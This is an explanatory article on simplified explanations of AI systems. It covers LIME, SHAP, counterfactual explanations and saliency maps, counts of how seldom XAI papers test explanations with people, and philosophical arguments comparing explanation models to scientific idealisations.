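# Do simplified explanations of complex AI systems work? The evidence, and why many explanation tools lack it

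## What a simplified explanation of an AI system is

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to research and tools meant to make an AI model's behaviour or outputs understandable to people. Most XAI tools produce post-hoc explanations, which means that a separate method explains a model's output after the model has been built. These explanations can take the form of a heat map over an image, a ranked list of factors or a paragraph of reasons, all far smaller than the model they describe. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short table of points, needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for people to follow its actual decision rule.

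*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the usual reason for simplifying: a simple model is its own best explanation, but a deep network is too hard to understand to serve as its own explanation, so a simpler "explanation model" has to be used instead. Even a small network can be too complex for a person to inspect. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes one that predicts law students' first-year grades from three inputs and has 941 weights, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

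The law also requires explanations in lending. A US creditor who refuses an application must give the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires that these "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). The EU's AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of decisions based on high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring.

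### One refused loan, several explanations

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany to train a random forest, a model that pools the outputs of many decision trees. The model predicted which applicants were bad credit risks. It estimated the risk for one applicant at 70%, which led to a refusal because the researchers had set the limit for approval at 25%.

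A feature attribution gives each input a score for its influence on the output. For this applicant, the three largest scores went to the length of the loan (48 months, against an average of about 18 among approved applicants), the balance of the checking account (under 200 marks) and the credit history, which counted in the applicant's favour. Few applicants would know what to do with a score such as +0.135, so the researchers had a language model turn the list into prose. The text ended by advising the applicant to ask for a loan of nearer 18 months. It was given the top rating for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output, because it correctly reported the data, the order and direction of the factors and the predicted risk. But the rating did not cover the advice, and the attribution alone cannot support it, because a large score for loan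 length does not establish that a shorter loan would have brought the risk under 25%.

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, either everywhere or near a single case. Near a particular loan application, it might be a short rule that predicted risk rises with each extra month of the loan and falls as the balance grows. The rule doesn't cover how the complex model behaves for other applicants, and it can be badly wrong if applied to them.

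A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered applicant x′ who gets the wanted output y′ and otherwise stays close to the real applicant x. It minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

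where f is the model, d measures distance, and λ grows until the output is near enough to the target. For d the paper suggests adding up the changes in all the features, each divided by that feature's typical spread, because this tends to yield answers that alter only a few of them. The choice matters. With a cruder distance, the search on the law-school data returned a student whose race was 0.3, in a dataset that coded race as 0 or 1.

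Many counterfactuals fit any one refusal, and a single one may depend on something the applicant cannot change. It also covers only some of the factors the model depends on, so, as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race played no role. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) repeats another criticism from earlier work, that counterfactuals tell people what to achieve but not how to achieve it. Someone earning £30,000 who is told they would have been approved on £45,000 learns nothing about how to earn that much, or what else would change along with their income.

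For images, the usual display is a saliency map, a feature attribution drawn as a heat map over the picture. Some tools highlight whole patches instead. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a poor classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then used highlighted patches to show that it relied on the snow. Either display shows which part of the image mattered, but the viewer has to guess which property of that part mattered. Some properties have no location, so no selection of patches could explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", an example from the same paper.

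Language models have brought two newer forms of explanation, the chain of thought and the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count both among post-hoc techniques. Suppose a bank had a language model assess the same application. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before or alongside its answer, might cite the 48 months and the low balance and conclude with a refusal. That text is also an output of the model, and fluent, sensible reasoning does not establish that the steps in it produced the answer. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite the language model's internal activity as a small number of active features. People then try to label these features, perhaps as "long repayment period" or "financial risk". The rewriting loses some of the activity, and the labels are hypotheses about what activates each feature.

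### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, builds a local surrogate and needs nothing from the original model except its outputs. It starts by describing the case x in on/off terms, such as which words a text contains or which patches of an image are visible. A program then makes thousands of altered copies by switching random parts off, runs each copy z through the model f and records the output. Each copy gets a weight according to its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. Finally the program fits a linear model g that makes the weighted squared error

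Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

as small as it can, where z′ is the on/off description of the copy, while using no more than K features. Those K features and their weights are the explanation. With 5,000 copies, a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

LIME leaves out whatever lies beyond the neighbourhood and whatever the on/off description cannot express. Because g is a linear fit, it also leaves out any non-linear behaviour close to the case. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where the model is highly non-linear even locally, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that loans pose a particular difficulty, because the refused applicant and the approved one with whom the bank compares them may be too far apart for a single linear fit to work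 for both.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing out winnings among players who earned them jointly. The players here are the features. The winnings are the gap between a base value, which is the model's average prediction when none of the applicant's details are known, and the prediction for this applicant. A program reveals the details one at a time and notes how far each moves the prediction. Since the order of revealing can change the amounts, the method averages over every possible order. For M features, the score of feature i is

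φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The scores add up exactly to the gap. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations which add up feature scores in this way, only this division meets three conditions at once: the total matches the model's output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes that feature's contribution larger. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so practical versions take shortcuts, and a common one is to treat the features as independent of one another.

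The averaging hides how factors combine. Shanklin and colleagues construct a refusal with four adverse factors, measured in log-odds (a rescaled probability). A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The short history is assigned the whole 4 in the half of all orders where it enters after heavy use, and nothing in the rest, so its average is 2. Heavy use also averages 2. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore name missed payments and inquiries, although correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one.

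SHAP also needs a comparison, and the scores depend on it. The version in this example, Baseline Shapley, swaps the applicant's details for those of an approved reference applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed the method in 2020, and Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo adapted it to explain credit refusals. Nair's team lists several possible references: an applicant with near-ideal values, a median one, or the nearest point at which the model would have approved the application. Each can produce a different set of reasons for the same refusal. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that the scores add up perfectly in every case, but that this does not make the chosen reference appropriate.

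### What the user of an explanation relies on

A bank, hospital or public agency that points to an explanation as a ground for using a model relies on four claims:

1. The explanation matches the model.
2. People who see the explanation understand the model better.
3. They then make better decisions, or find faults they would have missed.
4. That improvement justifies using the system for the task at hand.

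Evidence for any one of these does not establish the next. An explanation can match the model without helping anyone understand it. For example, a linear model with thousands of weights is a perfect description of itself, but Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that any user could make sense of it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the step from a correct explanation to human understanding "largely untested". They tested it using explanations whose accuracy they controlled, and even fully correct explanations enabled only some participants to predict the AI's answers well.

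Understanding a model does not necessarily improve decisions. A loan officer who has learned that longer loans raise the risk score can predict the model's refusals without knowing which are mistakes. Even if explanations help loan officers, the bank may do better with a simpler model or no model. Whether to use the system depends on those alternatives and on how serious the remaining errors are.

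Good results in a study may be poor evidence that an explanation matched the model. Baer and colleagues raise the possibility that people learn something useful from an imperfect explanation, provided it preserves enough of the right information.

US refusal notices show how one of these claims can hold while another fails. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the notices have two purposes: to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their real grounds, and to let applicants improve their record or correct errors in it. Suppose the entry for heavy credit use was a clerical mistake in the case of the applicant with four adverse factors. The notice would list the factors with the largest Shapley scores, correctly computed, but would leave out heavy credit use, so the applicant would have no reason to check that entry. Whether the notice is faithful depends on what "principal reason"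 means, but on either reading it doesn't help this applicant find the error.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted the ways of testing explanations into three levels, and researchers still use this scheme.

The most demanding kind of evaluation is application-grounded, in which real users do a real task. If a tool is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers count the errors doctors make when they use it to diagnose patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that such a study should compare the tool's explanations with those people write for one another, which is a harder standard than no explanation.

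Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people doing a simplified task, so researchers can recruit members of the public instead of specialists. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change for the model to give another answer. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Ribeiro and colleagues' test with the wolves and huskies is also human-grounded. They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using; afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change was large, but the researchers had planted the fault, and anyone could see it once the explanation highlighted a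 patch of snow.

In functional evaluation, a computer scores the explanation against a formal stand-in for quality, such as brevity or faithfulness, and no people are involved. In one such test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models that used at most ten features for any one case, so they knew in advance which features an explanation should identify. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is evidence that the explanation matches the model, at least for models simple enough to check. It doesn't show whether a reader would understand the explanation or act well on it.

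Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functional tests were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the stand-in. They wrote that researchers did not yet know which stand-ins predict success in which real uses. They imagined a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. One cell might record how well a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Filling each cell would take an experiment in a real application, which they expected to be expensive.

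Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about what to do with explanation tools. Critics such as Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that the field keeps producing tools without first settling what they are for or how to check that they work. Defenders answer that any account of something complicated has to leave most of it out, and that a simplified explanation is legitimate if it serves its user's purpose. A third group would stop relying on post-hoc explanations and either judge a system by its tested performance or use inherently interpretable models wherever the stakes are high, as Rudin (2018) urges in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

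## The case that explanation tools are used without evidence

To call a model explainable to people is to claim that some group of them, given the explanation, will understand something about the model that they did not before. Critics of explanation tools argue that this claim is empirical, like a claim about accuracy, and that most research making it never tests it. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, draw a comparison with medicine. A drug company may have sound biological reasons to expect a drug to work, and good results in mice, but it still runs clinical trials before selling the drug.

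Suh and colleagues point out that short texts in a reader's own language can still be confusing, and that experts who help to design an explanation method can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand it. Yet researchers often treat an explanation as obviously helpful because it is short or written in ordinary language. Even if people like an explanation, that doesn't prove that it helps them. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) drew on psychological research to report that people judge an explanation more by its relevance and usefulness than by the probability that the stated cause is true, and that they favour simple explanations over more probable ones. A loan applicant might therefore be happier to hear that the loan was too long than to read an accurate account of four interacting factors.

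An untested explanation may still be accurate and useful, but critics argue that anyone who offers it as a reason to rely on a system has to show that the explanation is both. They have counted published papers to find out how often researchers do this.

### Counts of research papers

In an early and very small survey, Miller and colleagues took 23 articles from the reading list for a 2017 workshop on XAI, then excluded one psychology review and five articles they judged off topic. Of the remaining 17, three were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate, four used data from human behavioural studies and ten did not. Suh and colleagues later misreported the survey as finding no empirical testing in any of the 23 articles, overlooking those four and the praise Miller and colleagues gave Ribeiro and colleagues for a series of experiments with people. Only one of the 17 based its method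 on a model of explanation from the social sciences. Miller and colleagues suspected that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves, much as programmers in charge of design tend to produce software that suits programmers.

A later and much larger review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), collected 606 papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced an XAI method, one in five evaluated it with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples, possibly hand-picked, in which the explanation looked reasonable. Such examples are weak evidence because a strange-looking explanation can come from a faulty model or from a faulty explanation method, and nobody can tell which by looking. For example, a heat map that highlights the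 snow behind a wolf looks wrong, but it may correctly show that the model relies on the snow.

Suh and colleagues tried to cover the whole field. They spent three months working with a professional librarian to refine a search of Scopus, a large database of research publications. The search looked for terms such as "explainable AI", "interpretable machine learning" or "XAI" in titles and abstracts, and excluded reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English. It returned 18,254 results. Only 253 of these also had a phrase such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "end-user feedback" in the title or abstract. Three people with a background in XAI checked whether each of the 253 reported any human experiment that tested the explanation method. They removed 16 papers as off topic. Of the other 237, 128 reported such an experiment, or 0.7% of the 18,254 search results.

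The remaining 109 papers gave various reasons for not running an experiment. Some claimed that their model was explainable by design and so didn't need one. Others trained the model on human data or compared its output with human labels, but didn't show anyone the explanations.

In the most recent count, Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 papers on explainability from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR between 2023 and 2025. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% reported a user study. The share that formally defined what they meant by explainability was also 11%, though these were not necessarily the same papers. Far more, 56%, claimed to have tested faithfulness. In a smaller check of two 2025 conferences, 19% of papers at the computer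 vision conference and 20% at the language processing conference reported a user study.

These percentages describe what the papers claimed, because the researchers did not ask the language model to judge the quality of the tests. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%, but the survey had 20 different questions, so that is little more than one check per question. The survey also covered models that are interpretable by design, and about twice as many papers claimed to study these as post-hoc tools. About 76% of the papers claimed to demonstrate a practical benefit by experiment, such as debugging a model or finding an accidental pattern it relied on, which counts somewhat against the critics. If those claims are sound, the field mainly lacks tests with people and has plenty of other experiments.

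### How reliable the 0.7% figure is

Suh and colleagues based their title on the 0.7% figure, but it is the least reliable of these numbers. Their search could find a human study only if the title or abstract used one of the listed phrases. These phrases combined words such as "human" and "user" with "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" and "interview", but not with "study". A paper whose abstract mentioned "a user study with 40 participants" but used none of the listed phrases would have been among the 18,001 counted as having no human evaluation. The search also missed any experiment described only in a paper's main text.

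The denominator may also include papers that mention XAI in their abstracts without claiming that anyone will understand anything better. Suh and colleagues concede that some research needs no human test, such as when scientists use an explanation to find a principle that specialists can check directly. They believe such papers are a small minority, but they did not count them. When they removed the same share of off-topic papers from the full set as they had found among the 253, the result stayed at about 0.7%. But all 253 mentioned people in connection with testing or feedback, so they are a poor guide to what the other 18,001 papers claimed.

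Their broader reply is that the conclusion would hold even if the true number of validated papers were ten times higher, because the share would still be only 7%. That is a fair answer to the objection that the search missed a few terms. But the other surveys suggest that the figure may be off by more than a factor of ten, at least for leading conferences, where Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of papers and Nauta and colleagues found them in about 20%. Pičulin's analysis of XAI user studies covers 607 papers, nearly five times as many as the 128.

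Quoting the higher percentage from the same data would be just as wrong. Of the 237 on-topic papers that mentioned human evaluation, 128 had a study, which is 54% (the paper's text once gives 56%). This group includes only papers that used words for testing with people, so it cannot represent the field. Even so, nearly half of them never tested their explanations on anyone. For research at leading conferences, a range of roughly one paper in ten to one in five is better supported than either extreme, and it is low enough to support the critics' argument.

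The presence of a study is also weak evidence in itself. Of the 128 papers that included one, 13 did not report how many people took part and three gave only an approximate number. Some relied on two or three specialists. Many recruited college students, although the intended users were doctors, pilots or cybersecurity experts. In many papers, the researchers simply asked participants whether the method was explainable, or had them compare it with a clearly worse alternative, such as one containing grammatical errors.

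### Applied research

Most people who use explanation tools download a software library such as SHAP, run it on their own model and present the result. *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) examined how often researchers who do this evaluate the explanations. It searched Scopus for applied papers from 2016 to 2022 that mentioned SHAP or LIME, and kept 187 that were open access, used a post-hoc method and described the resulting model as explainable or interpretable. It counted any experiment on the quality of the explanations as an evaluation, even a case study or a computed score with no human participants. By that standard, 152 of the 187 papers (81%) still had no evaluation.

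Of the 35 papers that evaluated their explanations, 16 were proposing their own method. Of the 138 that applied existing tools, only 19, or about 14%, tested the output. The review has limits, because it covered only open-access papers, selected for the two most popular libraries, and had one author do the manual reading. But a bank or hospital would probably try those libraries first.

An explanation tool that works in one setting may not work in another, so applied researchers may not be able to rely on the tests that the inventors of LIME and SHAP ran. For example, anyone can recognise a highlighted patch of snow, but even a specialist may not be able to say definitely what a patch of bright colour on a scan means.

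Mistakes in cancer imaging are serious and experts are available to check explanations, yet many studies don't validate them. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024, most of which used post-hoc explanations. They found no validation of the explanations in 178 studies (48%). Of the 193 that had some validation, 104 relied on experts or users, 74 mixed several approaches, 10 used quantitative measures and 8 compared the explanations with clinical or biological knowledge. These categories add up to 196 because some studies fall into more than one.

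The 52% validation rate is higher than the figures from computer science, but much of that validation was weak evidence. The experts were usually judging whether an explanation looked plausible, and a radiologist will find a heat map centred on a tumour plausible whether or not the model used the tumour to reach its answer. The quantitative measures were often diagnostic accuracy scores, which evaluate the model's predictions rather than its explanations. Validation rates also varied by type of scan, with 77% of mammography studies and 72% of ultrasound studies reporting some validation, compared with 45% for CT and 43% for MRI. Among studies that used SHAP, fewer than a third had experts assess whether its output agreed with clinical reasoning.

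Only 45 of the 371 studies reported building the model into software that supports clinical decisions. Most of these untested explanations were therefore still in research prototypes, so the review is better evidence of what researchers publish than of what hospitals use.

### What practitioners report

Published papers might give too bleak a picture if useful work goes unpublished. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls that he and his co-organisers were surprised by how few application papers their 2023 workshop on practical uses of XAI received. They wondered whether companies and applied fields were keeping their successes to themselves. To find out, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of the 43 who replied, nine had used only inherently interpretable models, so the main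 analysis covers the other 34. Twenty-four of these worked in universities and six in industry. They could give more than one answer to each question, and the numbers below are converted from the published percentages.

| Question | Answers from 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Kind of method used | Feature attribution 24; explanations in terms of concepts 10; counterfactuals 9; inherently interpretable models 9; explanations from language models 8; analysis of a model's internal computations 4; tracing outputs to training data 3 |
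| Reason for choosing it | Easy to implement or well documented 18; popular 16; backed by rigorous research 10; easy for the end user 8 |
| Intended audience | Machine learning researchers and practitioners 21; experts in other fields 17; non-experts 10 |
| Goal | Understanding patterns in data 20; enhancing trust 20; debugging or improving the model 18; complying with regulations 3 |
| How they checked correctness | Comparison with expert knowledge 15; sanity checks 13; quantitative measure 12; user study 4; no check, but the explanations matched expectations 5; no check, and unsure 3 |
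| Whether it helped | Significantly 15; moderately 11; slightly 5; not at all 1; not applicable 2 |
| Difficulties | Checking the quality of explanations 15; understanding results or explaining them to end users 15; fitting the method into existing work 13; computing resources or data 10; choosing settings 9; choosing a method 8; finding ready-made software 4 |

These respondents cared more about convenience and popularity than about research support. The 24 who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques, so they had not settled on a standard tool even for the most common kind of explanation. Only four ran a user study, and eight did not check correctness at all. Five of those eight assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations, so they would accept a wrong explanation if it was the one they expected.

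Yet 26 of the 34 said the tools had helped significantly or moderately, and only one said they had not helped at all. Critics have to take this seriously, since these people had used the tools on their own problems. But they were reporting satisfaction, and 15 of them did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer the survey. They also cite a 2020 finding by Kaur and colleagues that data scientists could be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused. All nine respondents who used only interpretable models also reported significant or moderate help, but nine people are too few for a comparison.

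### Why the evidence is missing

The plainest reason explanation tools lack evidence is that a user study takes longer and costs more than a computed score, and busy specialists are hard to recruit. Online workers are cheaper, but Nauta and colleagues report complaints that the platforms pay them badly and that other researchers can rarely replicate or even compare the results. Suh and colleagues are not persuaded by these objections, because AI researchers use the standard datasets for testing accuracy even though those also took a long time to assemble and contain human biases.

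Some researchers avoid user studies on principle. Nauta and colleagues cite Ancona and colleagues, who argued that such studies favour simple explanations close to what users expect, and so penalise methods that reflect the network more closely. This is a good reason to test faithfulness without human judges, but it doesn't support the disputed claim that people understand the result. Miller and colleagues accepted tests without people as valid, especially for methods in early development, and did not ask every paper to include a human experiment.

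Publishing incentives probably contribute, although the evidence for this is indirect. If 77% of the papers on this subject accepted by leading conferences propose new methods, a researcher who wants to publish has an obvious reason to propose another. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask reviewers to recognise a well-defined problem or a well-designed evaluation as a contribution in its own right. But reviewers' preferences cannot be the whole explanation, because acceptance figures don't include rejected papers, and the workshop that Srinivas describes had invited application papers and still received few.

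Explanations also have no ground truth, which is a harder problem. A bank can compare a predicted default with what the borrower later did, but it has no correct explanation to compare with the tool's. Researchers therefore have to use indirect tests. For saliency maps, they may randomise the model's weights to see whether the map changes, disturb the highlighted pixels, or retrain the model without them. Each test uses a different idea of faithfulness, so a method can pass one and fail another. Even a tool's settings may lack a clear meaning. LIME users have to choose how wide a neighbourhood to explain, and Moshkovitz and colleagues object that nobody has specified what aspect of the explanation this choice should control.

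They blame all this on researchers developing methods before deciding what the methods are for. A test needs a user, a task and a standard of success. "Enhancing trust", which 20 of the 34 practitioners gave as a goal, specifies none of these, and more trust in a faulty model would be harmful. Counterfactual explanations are easier to test because they have a definite objective.

Deep learning methods worked long before any theory explained why, and defenders of the present approach can cite that precedent. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress all along, because anyone could see that the models were making better predictions. Computer vision researchers, for example, agreed that a better score on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, meant a better method. XAI has no such test. Srinivas is not sure whether its tools let anyone do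 something new that would otherwise be hard, or whether any measurable claims about models have held up.

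## The case that simplification is useful and legitimate

Defenders of explanation tools point out that people's ordinary explanations leave out almost everything too. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, gives the example of an employee who says they were late because their bus was cancelled, which is enough without describing the rest of the morning. An explanation of an AI model has to leave out far more, and the amount grows with the model, because people can absorb only so much information.

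A surrogate model also contains falsehoods, since a neural network doesn't work like LIME's short linear formula. Rudin concluded that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that science has not historically required strict truth either, because scientists routinely build deliberate distortions, called idealisations, into their theories and models. This comparison with science is the defenders' main argument, but they can also cite practitioners who say the tools helped them and some experiments in which explanations improved people's decisions.

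### The argument from idealisation

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, develops the comparison in detail. He starts with what he calls the rationalisation objection, according to which post-hoc tools give people a false impression of understanding. He reconstructs it as an argument with three premises:

1. The explanation model computes a different function from the original model.
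2. It reproduces the original's outputs imperfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. A simple surrogate that matched the original perfectly would be just as accurate, so nobody would need the original. He rejects the third because many scientific models have both features and still help people understand things. He defines understanding as accepting an explanation that contains information about causal patterns and being able to use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity in which changing one thing changes another across a range of circumstances, possibly with exceptions.

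His simplest example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount of gas n through a constant R. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another. No such molecules exist, but a student can still use the law to work out how heating a sealed container changes the pressure inside it.

Research on vampire bats provides a more extreme example. These bats feed regurgitated blood to other bats that failed to find a meal. Biologists explain how this sharing could evolve by modelling it as a repeated game between two players, in which sharing pays off in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually, but the assumptions remove the chance effects that would otherwise hide the benefit of sharing.

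Fleisher identifies three benefits of idealisation in such cases and argues that LIME has all of them. Idealisations make a model simple enough to follow, as LIME's linear equation does. They can show what makes no difference, as when LIME greys out parts of a picture. They can also set aside real influences to isolate the pattern someone cares about. LIME does this by concentrating on small changes to the input, which a loan applicant can probably make more easily than large ones.

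Flagging a factor as unimportant is very different, however, from setting aside one that matters. The gas law leaves out the attraction between molecules because it hardly matters under ordinary conditions, whereas the bat model leaves out sexual reproduction because it does matter and would obscure the result. A greyed-out patch in a LIME picture could mean either. Fleisher himself says that LIME may show a feature as unimportant even though a larger change to it would alter the output. A biologist knows why the bat model assumes an infinite population, but someone looking at a LIME picture can't tell why a patch is grey.

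A badly wrong explanation could also be simple, grey out most of the picture and focus on small changes. Fleisher accepts that these features are only supporting evidence, and that explanation models have to meet the same standards as scientific ones, including successful prediction. He concedes that many current uses of XAI may not meet them, since LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same output and deliberate manipulation can defeat some tools. He concludes that nothing rules out success in principle. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects all post-hoc explanations because they are approximations, but it is not evidence that any particular tool works.

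The argument also does not cover every use of an explanation. Fleisher holds that people who are refused a loan are owed the true reasons. If the bank cites low income, then low income must have driven the decision. A developer looking for faults can tolerate a rough approximation that would be unacceptable in a refusal letter.

### Which falsehoods are acceptable

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that a representation can be false and still give people an objective understanding of something. His example is a subway map, which gets the distances between stations wrong, and often the routes of the tunnels, but has to show the right lines, stations and interchanges. Whether a model is "true enough", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, depends on what someone wants to do with it, so a map that works for changing trains may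 not be accurate enough for digging a new tunnel.

Páez thinks explanations of many machine learning models cannot meet the traditional requirement that explanations be true. He considers a standard example used to support the requirement, in which a homeowner who believes vandals burned down their house, when the real cause was faulty wiring, doesn't understand why it burned down. But an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge may well understand the collapse, although Newton's theory is strictly false. Newton's errors are far too small to affect the bridge, while the homeowner is wrong about the cause of the fire. An XAI tool that identifies the wrong feature as the cause of a model's output gives an explanation like the homeowner's, however simple and reasonable it looks.

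He therefore sets three conditions for a good interpretative model, his term for a simple model that stands in for a complex one. It must fit the original closely enough, come with enough information about its limitations, and be understandable to its intended users. Only experiments with people can show whether a model meets the third condition, and Páez complained that there were few. He cited one that compared formats such as decision tables and trees, but it tested only 51 business students. None of the methods in a large survey he consulted came with a real experiment on how long people needed to understand the explanation.

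Páez and Fleisher both defend simplified models but disagree about LIME. Fleisher uses it as his main example of a legitimate idealisation. Páez says that LIME and saliency maps provide only functional understanding, because neither examines how the model works. He considers this a weak basis for judging what the model would do in new circumstances, and prefers interpretative models that give some grasp of the whole system.

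Both connect understanding with what a person can do, such as answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, also propose defining understanding through human abilities. This makes the defence of simplification easier to test, because researchers can check whether an explanation gives people those abilities.

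Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter had already compared XAI methods with scientific models in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), but drew a much less favourable conclusion. They agree that a local approximation can be extremely useful to an expert who knows where it breaks down. For anyone else, they write, it is "at best" incomprehensible and "at worst misleading". Users need to know where the approximation is reliable, where it fails and where nobody knows how it behaves.

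An example about insects shows how easily an approximation can fail. Suppose someone believes a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. Learning that it has three wings wouldn't change their mind, since it has probably lost one, but learning that it has two might convince them that it is a fly. They would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. No single score for "wings" can describe this reasoning, because the effect of the wings depends on how many are missing and on the number of legs. A linear explanation still has to assign one. That score can be accurate for a small change and wrong for a larger one, and it doesn't show where it stops being accurate.

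Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer counterfactual explanations because a program can calculate them exactly, although someone still has to choose a relevant one. They also want people to be able to question and contest explanations, partly because the provider may have a reason to hide something. For example, a lender could attribute a decision to an applicant's postcode when the postcode was a proxy for a legally protected characteristic.

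### A gas law and a heat map

Physicists know when the ideal gas law fails and by roughly how much. The more accurate van der Waals equation includes one constant, a, for the attraction between molecules and another, b, for the space they occupy:

P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V².

For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation give pressures within half a percent of each other. For the same gas in a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 39. An engineer can therefore find out in advance whether the simpler law is accurate enough for a particular tank.

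A heat map rarely comes with anything comparable. Suppose one highlights the snow in a photograph that a classifier has labelled "wolf". Many tools make such maps by testing how the output changes when part of the image is missing, but a program can't remove pixels, so it has to replace them. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that replacing them with grey makes any grey part of the picture appear to have no effect. Replacing them with a blurred copy preserves the colours, so the classifier appears to ignore colour and rely on fine texture. Smooth white snow would change a lot if turned grey and very little if blurred, so two tools could disagree about whether the snow mattered to the same classifier in the same photograph.

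A viewer could use the map as an engineer uses the gas law only if they knew what the tool put in place of the missing pixels, how different a photograph could be before the map stopped applying, and how often such maps had been wrong about this classifier. In 2018, Mittelstadt and colleagues wrote that XAI research generally avoided this kind of testing. Mainali and Weber later reviewed applied papers and found that most did not evaluate their explanations at all, which suggests that researchers were still avoiding it.

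The comparison with science shows that an explanation can be false in places and still help people understand a model, but it can't replace the evidence that critics want. Much of that evidence is also what anyone defending a particular explanation on these grounds has to find out: where it is false, whether those errors matter for the task and whether its users know about them.

### Useful although incorrect

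Sarkar goes further than the other defenders and argues that a model and its explanation can both be incorrect and still be useful. He calls a model incorrect if it assumes things that don't exist or denies things that do, not if it is merely incomplete. For centuries astronomers predicted the planets' movements with epicycles, small circles whose centres moved along larger ones. The predictions were highly accurate and came with a satisfying explanation, although the theory wrongly placed the Earth at the centre.

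Sarkar also describes someone who writes a small program to correct spelling errors in a document. The program wrongly treats its dictionary as complete, so it mishandles technical jargon, but the writer can correct those words by hand. Sarkar argues that most uses of AI are similarly mundane, and cites interviews and diary studies in which people rarely wanted explanations from media recommendation systems or search autocompletion.

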